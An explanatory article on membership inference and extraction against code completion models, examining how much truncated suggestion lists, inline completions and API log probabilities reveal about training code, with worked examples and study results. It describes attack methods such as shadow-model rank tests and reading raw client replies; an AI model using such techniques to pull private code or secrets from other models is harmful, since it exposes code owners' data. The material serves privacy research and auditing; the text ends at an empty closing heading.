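# Truncated code completion lists and what they still reveal about training data

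## What is a truncated completion list, and what could leak through it?

A truncated completion list is the short menu of suggestions that a code editor shows while a programmer types. The model behind the menu predicts code in tokens, each of which is a word, a symbol or part of an identifier. It scores every token in its vocabulary, but the editor shows only the few with the highest scores. This truncation matters for privacy because models tend to predict code from their training data better than other code, so a token's place in the full ranking can give some evidence of whether the model was trained on that code.

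Completion models learn from very large collections of source code, much of it from public repositories on GitHub. In *Does Your Neural Code Completion Model Use My Code?*, Wan, Wan and colleagues (2024) asked whether an outsider can find out if a particular piece of code was in such a collection. They assume the outsider sees only part of the model's output, because the interface cuts the ranked list to fit the screen. Their example, from the completion plugin Tabnine, shows five tokens. They count this truncation among the difficulties a tester faces, and describe it as a way to save space, not to protect code.

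### From partial code to five suggestions

Suppose a programmer has typed these lines and paused after `return`:

```python
def load_settings(path):
    with open(path) as f:
        return
```

The editor sends the partial code to the model, which splits it into tokens and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Vocabularies are large: those of the four models that Wan and colleagues tested ran from 49,152 tokens to 100,002. A logit can be any number, so the model turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The results are all positive and add up to 1. Sorting them gives each token a rank, with 1 the most likely. With invented figures, the outcome might be:

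| Token | Logit | Probability | Rank | On screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `json` | 9.22 | 0.46 | 1 | yes |
| `f` | 8.44 | 0.21 | 2 | yes |
| `yaml` | 7.88 | 0.12 | 3 | yes |
| `dict` | 7.00 | 0.05 | 4 | yes |
| `{` | 6.78 | 0.04 | 5 | yes |
| `ast` | 6.09 | 0.02 | 6 | no |
| `toml` | 5.80 | 0.015 | 7 | no |
| all others | lower | 0.085 together | 8 and below | no |

Suppose somebody wants to know whether the model trained on a particular file, and the true token, the one that comes next in that file, is `toml`. The model ranks `toml` seventh, but the menu shows only the top five, so the person learns only that it ranked sixth or lower. If the model had never trained on the file, `toml` might have ranked 40th, and the menu could have looked the same. If training had raised it to third, the menu would have shown it.

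A tester can feed in the file one token at a time and note the rank of the true token at each step. Wan and colleagues give a toy example with five positions, where the ranks are 2, 3, 6, 10 and 7. With a list of only five items, the tester would see the tokens ranked 2 and 3 but not the other three.

This cut is called output truncation, and it changes only how much of the ranking an observer sees. It is easy to confuse with top-k sampling, which limits the tokens a model may pick while it generates text and so changes what the model can write. For instance, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) used a top-k setting of 40 in the main experiments of *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*.

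### Four levels of access

What a tester can do depends on what the service returns. For the request above, with k set to 5, the possibilities are:

| Access | What the observer receives | What follows about `toml` |
|---|---|---|
| Full probability vector | a probability for every token | probability 0.015, rank 7 |
| Top k with probabilities | five tokens and their probabilities | rank 6 or lower, probability at most 0.04 |
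| Top k in order only | five tokens, likeliest first | rank 6 or lower |
| Single suggestion | `json` | not rank 1 |

With the full vector, the tester can calculate the loss on the true token, which is the negative of its log probability. Here that is −ln 0.015, or about 4.2. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so a low loss hints that the model has seen the code before. With only the top five probabilities, the tester cannot calculate the loss for `toml`, but can tell that its probability is at most 0.04 because it ranks below `{`. This holds if the service reports probabilities over the whole vocabulary and does not rescale the five to add up to 1. If the service lists the tokens without probabilities, the tester cannot work out this limit.

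Wan and colleagues say that real completion services mostly give users a ranked list without probabilities. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models*, had already made the same assumption in their tests of word prediction, translation and dialogue. Their auditor sees ranked words without probabilities. In some experiments the auditor sees only the top of the ranking, and in the hardest case only one word.

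A single suggestion in an editor may be a whole line or block of code. *Gotcha! This Model Uses My Code!* (2023) considers this case, where the tester submits partial code and gets back only the text of a completion, without ranks, probabilities or logits. The crudest test is to classify the code as a training sample if the completion matches the true continuation exactly, which *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* (2025) calls GT-Match.

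### Testing code one has, obtaining code one lacks

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given sample was in its training data. A sample that was there is a member, and one that was not is a non-member. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines the task as a game. A challenger trains a model on a dataset, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the adversary a sample from that dataset or a fresh one from the same source. The adversary queries the model and guesses which it was. The adversary has the complete sample throughout, just as the tester in the example above already knows that the file says `toml`. The adversary can therefore learn only one bit of information, which is whether the sample was a member.

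Extraction means making a model output text from its training data. Researchers commonly measure it by splitting a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, prompting the model with the prefix and checking whether it outputs the suffix exactly. Cooper and colleagues calculate the probability of an exact match by multiplying the probabilities of the successive suffix tokens. This product shrinks quickly as the suffix gets longer. If every token in a 50-token suffix has a probability of 90%, the whole suffix has a probability of $0.9^{50}$, about 0.5%. When a model gives a long suffix an appreciable probability, it has therefore almost always memorised that specific text, not just the general patterns in it.

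A researcher measuring extraction can compare the model's output with the real suffix, but an attacker does not have that suffix. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) explains that membership inference requires candidate samples, while extraction requires a long enough prefix and a way to tell whether the output is genuine. Membership inference can provide this check. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) describes an attack in which the adversary has the model generate many texts, then sorts them by how likely each is to have been in the training data.

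Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, found no correlation between how easily a sample can be extracted and whether membership tests catch it. So a short list could hamper one attack and do little about the other, particularly since a model can write out a passage using only its top token at each step, while a rank test also uses tokens ranked much lower.

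### The owner and the attacker

Wan and colleagues consider two possible users of a membership test. One is a code owner who published work under a licence and suspects that a provider trained on it without following the terms. The other is an attacker looking for private code or the secrets in it.

A current lawsuit illustrates the owner's concern. Programmers with licensed code in public GitHub repositories sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, alleging that the completion tool Copilot sometimes reproduces their code almost verbatim without attribution. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, decided in September by the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, Miller (2026) found that the plaintiffs had standing because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury, but affirmed the dismissal of their claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The court reasoned that Copilot creates new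 works that never contained copyright information, rather than removing it from existing copies. It did not consider a separate theory about the input side, which the plaintiffs had forfeited. Membership in the training data was hardly at issue, since the complaint already alleges that Copilot trained on all available public repositories. A membership test is more useful to an owner who suspects a model whose training data is undisclosed.

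An attacker may be looking for an email address, a password or an access key. Wan and colleagues show that StarCoder, a large code model, filled in a username, email address, birthday and password when asked for a user-configuration script. Private code can also reach a training set. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the company trains on inputs, outputs and code snippets from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users from 24 April 2026, unless they opt out. GitHub does not train on stored private repositories, but the policy covers snippets that Copilot processes while someone works in one. The material GitHub may collect includes the code around the cursor, file names and repository structure. Business and Enterprise accounts are exempt, and the company applies filters meant to detect and remove sensitive data.

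An owner and an attacker can send the same queries and read the same ranks, but their mistakes have different consequences. An attacker who mistakes an invented password for a real one wastes some effort, while an owner who gets it wrong falsely accuses a company.

### Shadow models, AUC and false positives

Neither of them knows in advance what ranks to expect from a member, so the tester needs a comparison. The tester trains a shadow model on one set of samples, holds back another set, and queries the model with both. Since the tester chose the split, they know which outputs come from members. Song and Shmatikov train several shadow models and collect the ranks of the true words in each user's text. They count how many ranks fall into each of a fixed number of ranges, and train a classifier to tell members from non-members by those counts. They then apply the classifier to the real target's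 output. Wan and colleagues' test, CodeMI, applies this procedure to code.

All this depends on the shadow model resembling the target. *Effective Code Membership Inference* warns that imitating a large commercial code model takes a lot of computing power, and that small substitutes often behave differently from it.

The usual score for a membership test is its AUC, the chance that it rates a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models for comparison, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, but their attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions.

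Even a respectable AUC is little evidence that any one verdict is right. Carlini and colleagues ran a simple loss test on an image classifier, and it was right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of samples with the lowest loss, where a verdict of "member" should have been most reliable, it was right 48% of the time. They argue for fixing a low false positive rate, meaning the share of non-members that the test wrongly flags, and reporting how many members it still catches.

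Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, show how far apart the two measures can be. They inserted documents into the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, and used the official version, trained without those documents, for comparison. The test had an AUC of 0.767 but caught only 3.8% of members when the false positive rate was held at 1%. If 20 of 10,000 documents (0.2%) are members, the test will catch about one of them and wrongly flag about 100 of the others, so more than 99% of its flags will be false. If half the documents are members, 79% of its flags will be correct. The documents were mostly papers, encyclopedia pages and forum posts, not code, but the test was helped by having a log probability for every token and a comparison model that no outsider would have.

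Testing a whole collection gives better odds of detection. In the same study, 13 inserted documents, each paired with a similar one left out, were enough for an 80% chance of detecting the training at the usual 5% significance level. A repository with many files looks more like that case than a single function does, provided the owner can find comparable files that the model wasn't trained on and a close enough reference model.

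Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that a deeper problem prevents these tests from proving a real accusation. To convince a judge, the owner must show that the test would rarely flag a model trained without the code. Outsiders can't produce that version of a commercial model, so they can't measure how often the test would flag it. Samples written after the training data was collected are a poor substitute because they differ from older ones in other ways. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that a developer can sharply weaken the tests they tried by paraphrasing text before training on it.

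Zhang and colleagues accept some kinds of proof that a model trained on particular code. Before publishing the code, its owner can pick a random string from N possibilities and insert it. Later, the owner ranks all N strings by the model's loss. If the model never trained on the chosen string, the chance that it falls among the k lowest losses is at most k/N, so with 1,000 strings it would have at most a 0.1% chance of ranking first. Computing those losses requires the model's probabilities, which a list of five completions without scores doesn't include. Zhang and colleagues also accept verbatim extraction of a long passage, reasoning that a model would almost never produce one without having trained on it.

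## What do editors and model APIs reveal today?

An editor that shows five suggestions may have received more. The model samples tokens, the service composes a reply, and the editor displays some or all of it. Information can be lost at each stage, and how much a tester can recover depends on where it was lost.

### Three places to cut the output

*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) describes the usual way tokens are sampled in model APIs, the interfaces through which other programs send requests to a model. The service divides the logits by a temperature, which controls how random the output is, and applies softmax to get probabilities. It then sets the probability of every token outside a chosen group to zero, rescales the rest to add up to 1, and draws a token. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until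 their combined probability reaches p, so the size of its group changes from one position to the next.

In the `load_settings` example, a top-k setting of 5 at temperature 1 would keep the tokens from `json` to `{`, which together hold 88% of the probability. Rescaling would raise `json` from 0.46 to about 0.52. `toml` would drop from 0.015 to zero, so the model could never write it at that position, however often the tester asked. With top-p set to 0.8, only the first four tokens would remain.

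The service then decides what to send, separately from how it samples. One service might always pick the most likely token but still report probabilities for twenty candidates. Another might sample from the whole vocabulary but return only text. `toml` would then appear in about 1.5% of completions, even though it would never appear in a five-item menu.

Finally, the client, the part of the editor that talks to the service, can drop or shorten the completions it receives. TabbyML's *Create Tabby extension with Language Server Protocol* describes a client for the Tabby coding assistant that filters out low-quality completions, removes duplicates and limits the length of suggestions.

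When the client shortens the list, a tester can still recover everything the server sent, because they control the computer on which the client runs. They can log the replies, modify the client, or write a small program that sends the same requests without an editor. Encryption between the editor and the server doesn't prevent this, because it keeps out third parties and the tester is at one end of the connection. If the server sends twenty suggestions and the editor shows five, the tester can read all twenty, but reading the replies reveals nothing extra if the server sends only five.

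### Tabnine's five items

Tabnine's protocol helps show where the number five comes from in Wan and colleagues' example menu. According to Tabnine's guide for plugin writers, the editor starts Tabnine as a separate process on the user's computer. The plugin sends it the text before and after the cursor, and can add a field called `max_num_results`. The guide's only condition on that number is that it must be positive. A programmer can also start Tabnine in a terminal and paste in a request by hand, without an editor.

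Tabnine plugins request different numbers of results. *Code Autocomplete*, an unofficial client for the editor VS Code by svipas, requests five by default and allows no more. The sample configuration for *cmp-tabnine*, a plugin for the editor Neovim by tzachar, requests 20, while LazyVim's *Tabnine*, part of a ready-made Neovim set-up, requests three. So the limit of five came at least partly from the client. A request for 20 may still return fewer results, because the number requested is a maximum and the Tabnine program may have its own lower limit.

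Even a longer list would contain pieces of text to insert, rather than the model's ranking of single tokens. In one of the guide's examples, Tabnine completes `if (x == ` with `0) {` and adds the matching closing brace. Wan and colleagues note that completions on Tabnine's free account were typically two or three words long. The fifth item on such a list may therefore begin with the same token as the first, so an item's position doesn't give the rank of its first token.

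The reply has no field for a rank or a probability. It has an optional text field called `detail`, and an older client displayed a percentage from it, such as 41%. The guide does not define that percentage as the probability of a token.

Files in the local project can also mislead a tester. Tabnine keeps an index of the user's files, and a plugin can request that it add a file the user has not yet worked on. If the file under test is in the open project, Tabnine might suggest its contents even if the model never trained on them. A careful tester would use an empty project and supply only the code before the position being tested.

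Tabnine's *Introducing inline code completions* (2022) announced that grey text in the current line would replace the menu as the default display, partly because whole lines and functions fit better there than in a pop-up. Tabnine's *Code Completions* describes this grey text as an addition to the editor's own pop-up suggestions. Version 3.51.0 of the official VS Code client still has keyboard bindings for both displays, but no setting for list length. Tabnine ended its free Basic plan on 2 April 2025, according to its *From Pixels to Production*. Real Python reports that Tabnine now sells enterprise plans and that the software-testing company Tricentis bought it in July 2026.

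### Copilot and other inline suggestions

GitHub Copilot, like Tabnine, now shows its suggestions in the text itself. VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025) announced the release of the client code for these suggestions. The client handles two kinds: "ghost text", which continues the code at the cursor, and next edit suggestions, which predict where the programmer will make a change. It shows ghost text when available and a next edit suggestion otherwise.

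Before it sends a request, the client checks whether the programmer is typing what an earlier suggestion predicted, whether its cache holds a suitable suggestion, and whether an earlier request is still running. If none of these is true, it gathers context from the current file, other open files and the workspace, and sends a new prompt. When the output arrives, the client adjusts it to fit the code's style, indentation and syntax, then decides whether to show one line or several.

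These steps make the screen a poor record of what the model wrote. In an exact-match test, the model might reproduce the next four lines of a file perfectly, but the client could change their indentation or show only the first. A tester who records the raw reply can compare all four lines. The tester also needs to close any other copy of the file, since the client could put it in the prompt and the model could copy it from there.

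VS Code's announcement doesn't list the fields in the server's reply, so it's unclear from the announcement whether Copilot's client receives probabilities. It mentions "confidence" as one basis for choosing between one line and several, but doesn't explain how the client measures it. Because the code is public, a tester can check which fields the client requests and modify the client to save the full reply.

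Copilot sometimes offers more than one suggestion for the same position. VS Code has buttons to step through them, and GitHub's *Keyboard shortcuts* lists a shortcut that opens further suggestions in a separate pane. Each suggestion is an alternative completion that may be several lines long. A tester can check all of them for a match, but their order doesn't reveal the rank of the next token.

JetBrains' programming editors also display a grey suggestion in the line. Users can accept all of it, one line or one word, as *Inline code completion* explains. Accepting a suggestion word by word doesn't reveal the model's alternatives for each word. Continue, an extension that adds AI completion to existing editors, works similarly and has a shortcut for requesting a new suggestion after the user dismisses one. A tester who sees only the screen in these tools needs methods that work on a single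 visible suggestion.

VS Code still has the old pop-up list, but much of it consists of snippets, words and suggestions from language servers rather than completions ranked by an AI model. Language servers are programs that analyse code to work out, for example, which methods an object has. A method's position in that list is therefore no evidence about anyone's training data.

AI suggestions can still appear in completion lists too. The Language Server Protocol, a shared standard for communication between editors and language servers, has separate requests for completion lists and inline completions. TabbyML's *Tabby Agent* supports both. The Neovim plugins for Tabnine also show its suggestions in a completion menu. The five-item list format therefore still exists, but typical users of Copilot, Tabnine or JetBrains' assistant no longer see it by default.

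### Log probabilities from an API

A tester who can query a model directly may learn more than an editor displays. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* documents a setting, `top_logprobs`, that returns up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, with their log probabilities. In the example, `toml` ranks seventh and would appear with a log probability of about −4.2.

This interface returns log probabilities only for text the model writes, not for text the tester supplies. Testing a 1,000-token file therefore takes roughly 1,000 requests, one for each position. A chat model may also start an explanation instead of continuing the code.

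OpenAI used to allow only five candidates, according to its *Using logprobs* (2023). An older interface for plain text completion had the same limit but always added the token the model had picked, according to RubyDoc.info's *Method*. If the model picked `toml`, the tester would get its log probability even though it ranked seventh. In the current interface, a token outside the top 20 gets the placeholder value −9999.0. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a scheduled shutdown date of 28 September 2026 for several of the older completion models.

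The newest models are more restrictive because they are mostly used with reasoning, where the model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from a request unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so they return no log probabilities. Other models in the family can return them, as could the earlier GPT-5.6.

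Liu and colleagues' April 2026 survey lists GPT-5 as returning no probabilities. That fits the original GPT-5, where users cannot turn reasoning off, but not every later model in the series. Documentation also doesn't always match what users get. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported that requests to GPT-5.2 with reasoning off had stopped working a few days earlier. Another found that GPT-5.4 models returned the log probability of the chosen token but an empty list of alternatives.

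Liu and colleagues give a limit of five log probabilities for Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI models, and 20 for Google's Gemini. Microsoft lists log probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models, so its limit of five can apply only to other models. A user in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, got an error after requesting log probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash through an interface that imitates OpenAI's. This does not contradict the limit of 20 in Google's own interface, but it means that access to log probabilities from the same model can depend on the interface.

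| Model or service | Log probabilities | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | up to 20 per position | OpenAI, Liu and colleagues |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | only with reasoning off | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | none | OpenAI |
| Azure OpenAI, reasoning models | none | Microsoft |
| Azure OpenAI, other models | up to 5 | Liu and colleagues |
| Gemini | up to 20 | Liu and colleagues |
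| Claude | none | Liu and colleagues |

Some model APIs withhold probabilities but still give callers some control over sampling. Liu and colleagues list Claude as offering this control, but not GPT-5. Where callers can raise the top-k or top-p setting, they can let less likely tokens into the text. OpenAI's API also has a `logit_bias` setting, which adds a chosen amount to a token's logit and might help a tester reveal a hidden token.

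### When the user has the weights

All of these limits apply only when the provider runs the model. Someone who has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it and compute a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A standard language model computes the logits for every position in a single pass, so a file of 1,000 tokens doesn't require a thousand requests. The person running the model can see the full ranking even if an editor using the same model shows only five suggestions or one. Cooper and colleagues' extraction measurements depended on this kind of access.

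Users can have a model's weights on their machines even if the model isn't public. Tabnine's guide for plugin writers mentions a "local deep model" that the program can download and load on the user's machine. A vendor can make such a model harder to inspect by storing it in an undocumented or encrypted format. But the program has to decode the weights to use them, so a skilled user who controls the machine may be able to recover them.

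When a company runs a code assistant on its own servers, an employee who administers them may be able to read the model's full output, including the ranking that truncation hides from colleagues who see only suggestions in an editor. Real Python notes that private installations of Tabnine can use a model fine-tuned, or trained further, on the customer's own code.

In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) at JetBrains Research fine-tuned Mellum, a code model whose base version is public, on internal JetBrains code. The company did not deploy the resulting research model. They assume an attacker who has the base model but not the fine-tuned weights, and who gets a loss or token probabilities from an API. The JetBrains editor displays less than that, so their attack results don't directly measure what an ordinary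 user could learn from the screen.

In such a case, truncation can still hide part of the fine-tuned model's output, but it does not protect code in the base model's training data. The attacker can also compare the fine-tuned model with the public base model. If the fine-tuned model ranks the tokens of a private function near the top and the base model ranks them much lower, the difference suggests that the fine-tuning data contained that function or something very similar.

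## Why does a token's rank reveal training data?

When a model trains on a passage, it assigns each token a higher probability of following the text before it. The increase tends to be largest for the tokens that were hardest to predict, though even a large increase may not make a token the model's first choice. In 2019, Song and Shmatikov found that their models ranked relatively rare words much higher in sentences from the training data than in unfamiliar ones.

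The 2019 study used three text generators. One predicted the next word in Reddit comments, one translated TED talks from English to French, and one wrote replies in film dialogue. All were small, one-layer recurrent networks, which read text word by word and keep a running summary of it. Each had a vocabulary of 5,000 words and was trained on text from 300 people or film characters. Today's code models are much larger and use a different design, the transformer, so the 2019 figures are more useful for understanding the mechanism than for estimating how much a current editor leaks.

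The effect was almost invisible in the Reddit model's accuracy. The model's first choice was right for 18.4% of the words in its training comments and 20.6% of the words in other people's comments, so it did slightly better on text it had never seen. Yet the full rankings were enough to separate the people in the training data from the others without error. The most frequent fifth of the vocabulary made up about 87% of the Reddit training text, and the model gave those words nearly the same probabilities in both sets of comments. The probabilities differed among the other 4,000 words, which were too rare to change the average much.

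### How training moves a token up the ranking

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, explain the pattern with the gradient, which gives the direction of each training step. At a single position, the step pushes each logit in proportion to

$$\Delta z_i \propto y_i - p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the true token and 0 for every other token. A true token with a probability of 95% gets a push of only 0.05, while one with a probability of 1.5% gets a push of 0.985.

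In the `load_settings` example, the true token `toml` ranked seventh. If one training step changed the logits by exactly $y_i - p_i$, the ranking would change like this:

| Token | Logit before | Change | Logit after | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `json` | 9.22 | −0.46 | 8.76 | 1 | 1 |
| `f` | 8.44 | −0.21 | 8.23 | 2 | 2 |
| `yaml` | 7.88 | −0.12 | 7.76 | 3 | 3 |
| `dict` | 7.00 | −0.05 | 6.95 | 4 | 4 |
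| `toml` | 5.80 | +0.99 | 6.79 | 7 | 5 |
| `{` | 6.78 | −0.04 | 6.74 | 5 | 6 |
| `ast` | 6.09 | −0.02 | 6.07 | 6 | 7 |

The probability of `toml` would rise from 1.5% to about 5%, which is enough to put it on the five-item list. `json` would still come first, so an accuracy test would count the prediction as wrong both before and after. Real training is less predictable, because it changes the model's weights rather than the logits directly, and other training examples affect the same weights.

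Ilić and colleagues checked the prediction by comparing each true token's rank before and after fine-tuning. One of their models was Stable-Code-3B, a code model they fine-tuned on Python. Where its first choice was wrong, the true token had moved up 49.5% of the time in members and 40.4% of the time in non-members. Where its first choice was right, the figures were 7.7% and 6.3%. GPT-2, a small and much older language model, showed the same contrast on encyclopedia text, where the gaps between members and non-members were 17 and 4 percentage points. The signal is far weaker in models that have only trained on web-scale data, where any one file is a tiny part of the training data.

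A tester who sees only the top suggestion misses the true token at the positions where its rank would be most informative. A list of five suggestions shows the token at those positions only when it ranks second to fifth.

Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026), in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, also found the strongest evidence at tokens to which the model gave low probability. Their test counts how many of a text's least likely tokens became more probable after fine-tuning. On a version of Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B fine-tuned on synthetic clinical notes, it had an AUC of 0.735, against 0.675 for a test that compared the likelihood of the whole text. The whole-text test did better on film reviews, so easy tokens can also be useful.

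Song and Shmatikov suspected that their models learned general patterns for common words but memorised particular sequences containing rarer ones. To test this, they switched off random parts of the Reddit and translation networks and measured accuracy on the training text. Accuracy fell faster for rarer words, which suggests that those predictions depended on specific units. This fits their explanation, but accuracy might also have fallen faster because the training text contained fewer examples of those words.

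### Judging a person's whole collection

A gap of nine percentage points is weak evidence at a single position. If a tester took one position in the Python experiment where the first choice was wrong, and noted only whether the true token had moved up, the AUC would be about 0.55. With 100 such positions it would be about 0.90, if they were independent. Tokens in the same file are related, so the real improvement would be smaller, but combining many positions would still help.

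Song and Shmatikov combine ranks from many texts by the same person. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The tester trains ten shadow models, each on texts from a random half of a group of people, and records the rank of the true word at every position in everyone's texts.
2. The tester sorts each person's ranks into a histogram with equal bins. For a vocabulary of 5,000 words and 100 bins, the first bin would count ranks 1 to 50, the second 51 to 100, and so on.
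3. If the model returns a shortened list, the tester adds one more number: how many true words were missing from it.
4. The tester uses these counts to train a linear classifier, which multiplies each count by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The tester then applies it to the target model's output for one person's texts.

To illustrate the first step, Song and Shmatikov use the translation of "I love you" as "Je t'aime", where the model might rank "Je" second and "t'aime" 213th. With the full ranking, both numbers go into the histogram, but with a five-word list only the 2 does, and "t'aime" is counted as a missing word.

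The classifier labels each person, not each text. The Reddit users in the study had each written 150 to 500 comments, with an average of 247. In code, the nearest equivalent would be a developer's collected work or a large repository, so these results provide little evidence about whether a tester could recognise a single function.

With full rankings and unlimited queries, the test made no errors on any of the three tasks. When the tester didn't know how the target had been set up and used shadow models of a different type and size, the AUC was still at least 0.98. Each person was harder to detect when the training data included more people. For a Reddit model trained on 4,000 people, the AUC was around 0.9, but more than a fifth of the people the test flagged were not in the data. Performance fell further at 10,000 people, and Song and Shmatikov expected the test to fail on models trained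 on many tens of thousands.

*User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) compared a fine-tuned model with its public base model to avoid the computation needed to train shadow models. The attack averaged the difference in log probability over several texts by the same person, none of them in the fine-tuning data. This gave an AUC of 0.88 for senders of Enron emails, 0.66 for news sites and 0.56 for Reddit users. The Enron data had only 136 senders, so each made up a larger share of it, and emails contain distinctive names and signatures.

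*Source-balanced Capped Fisher* (Liu, Zou and Zhu, 2026) also reports that combining evidence from several texts worked better than looking for one striking text. For comments by developers of the Chromium browser, averaging the scores of up to 16 texts gave an AUC of 0.618, while using only the highest score gave 0.553. The paper's own method, which limits how much any one text can contribute, reached 0.635. Both of these newer tests need the probability of every true token.

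### What happens when the list gets shorter

Song and Shmatikov repeated their test with shortened lists. These are the AUCs when the shadow models trained on the same kind of text as the target:

| Words shown | Reddit word prediction | Film dialogue | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.549 | 0.618 | 0.785 |
| 5 | 0.572 | 0.642 | 0.838 |
| 50 | 0.648 | 0.660 | 0.973 |
| 100 | 0.788 | 0.714 | 0.981 |
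| 500 | 0.998 | 0.975 | 0.988 |

For Reddit and dialogue, limiting the list to five words removed most of the evidence. Suppose training moved a rare word from 2,000th to 400th. A tester who could see the top 500 words would notice the improvement, but with only the top five or 100, the word would be missing both before and after training. Many of the useful changes in the Reddit model seem to have involved words ranked between 100th and 500th, since the AUC rose from 0.788 with 100 words to 0.998 with 500.

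The histogram may also discard some of the information in the five visible positions. If each bin covers 50 ranks, all five positions fall into the first bin. The histogram then gives the classifier only the number of true words on the list and the number missing, so the classifier can't distinguish first place from fifth.

With one word shown, the test can only compare how often the model's first choice was right. That explains why the test was barely better than guessing on Reddit, where the model was no more accurate on its training comments than on new ones.

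A list of 500 words covered a tenth of this small vocabulary. For the code models in Wan and colleagues' study, a tenth would be more than 4,900 tokens. Scaling the table up by that ratio would be wrong, though, because the results depend on how far down the ranking the true tokens are, and code can be more predictable than Reddit comments.

The tester may not have text that resembles the training data, so Song and Shmatikov also trained shadow models on Wikipedia articles, European Parliament proceedings and technical-support chats. With five words shown, the AUC was 0.525 for Reddit, 0.643 for dialogue and 0.834 for translation. Only the Reddit AUC was much lower than with shadow models trained on similar text.

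The decision threshold learned from Wikipedia transferred to Reddit less well than the AUC did. With 50 words shown, the Reddit test had an AUC of 0.659 but flagged 98% of members and about 97% of non-members. Members still scored somewhat higher on average, but nearly all the scores were above the threshold.

### Why translation leaked so much more

The English sentence narrows a translation model's output to far fewer plausible French words than there are plausible continuations of a Reddit comment. On new text, the translation model's top-ranked word was correct 53.5% of the time, compared with 20.6% for Reddit and 26.4% for dialogue. The correct word was therefore more often near the top of the ranking, where a short list could show changes in its rank.

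The translation model also fitted its training text more closely. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 62% higher on new text than on training text, compared with 34% for the dialogue model and 11% for the Reddit model. Sorting the three tasks by AUC at five words gives the same order. Even the translation model's first choice revealed something about its training data, since it was right for 58.7% of words in the training text, about five percentage points more than in new text. When Song and Shmatikov switched off parts of the networks, they also found more signs of memorisation in the translation model than in the Reddit one.

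Not every translation system leaks as much. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Hisamoto, Post and Duh, 2019) tested a six-layer transformer trained on about 10 million sentence pairs. The tester saw only the finished translation and compared it with the known one. For single sentences, the tests were right between 49.9% and 50.4% of the time, no better than guessing. For groups of 500 sentences, the best result was 61%, and only after a correction for the target model translating better than the shadow models.

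The much larger training set probably explains part of the difference, and so does the tester's access to the model. In Song and Shmatikov's set-up, the model predicts each word after receiving the correct words before it, so one early mistake doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. Code completion tools are easier to test this way than public translation services, which usually don't let users supply half of the translation. In a code editor, a programmer can type the real code up to any point and ask what comes next.

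### Choosing texts with rare words

A tester with a limited number of queries can improve the odds of detecting training data by choosing them well. Song and Shmatikov added up the frequencies of the words in each text and queried the model with the texts that had the lowest totals. This favours texts with rare words, and also short texts, since every extra word adds to the total.

A single query chosen this way gave an AUC between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on the task, and eight gave nearly perfect results. With randomly chosen texts, the test performed poorly when it used fewer than eight queries. With 32 queries, it scored above 0.9 on every measure for all three tasks.

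Those results used full rankings. With a five-item list, choosing rare words could backfire, because they are the most likely to stay off the list whether or not the model trained on them. The best word for a short list would rank just outside it if the model hadn't trained on the word and just inside it if it had, like `toml` in the example above. Frequency alone isn't enough to identify such words.

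The tester doesn't need a perfect copy of the training text either. Song and Shmatikov used Google's translation service to translate the Reddit comments into Japanese and back, which garbled many of them. The test still had an AUC of 0.858 on the garbled comments, although it caught only 17% of members because its threshold came from clean text. The threshold also failed when only half of a person's texts had been in the training data. In that case, the test missed nearly every member for translation models, even though members still scored higher than non-members.

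### A model on which the test failed

Song and Shmatikov also trained a Reddit model with differential privacy, which here puts a mathematical limit on how much any one person's comments can change the model's behaviour. The test did no better than guessing on this model. The model was trained on comments from 5,000 people, but that number can't explain the result, because the test still had an AUC of about 0.9 on an ordinary model trained on comments from 4,000.

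The test failed on the private model because the model ranked the true words almost the same in comments it had trained on and in new ones. For the less common half of the vocabulary, it placed the true word around 3,000th out of 5,000 in both, so a longer list would not have helped the tester.

The protection made the model less useful. It predicted 15% of words correctly, while an ordinary model trained on data from only 100 people predicted 20%. It hardly ever suggested rare words, which would be a serious fault in a code completion tool, where the next token is often the name of a function or variable that appears in only one project.

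## Do rank tests work on code completion models?

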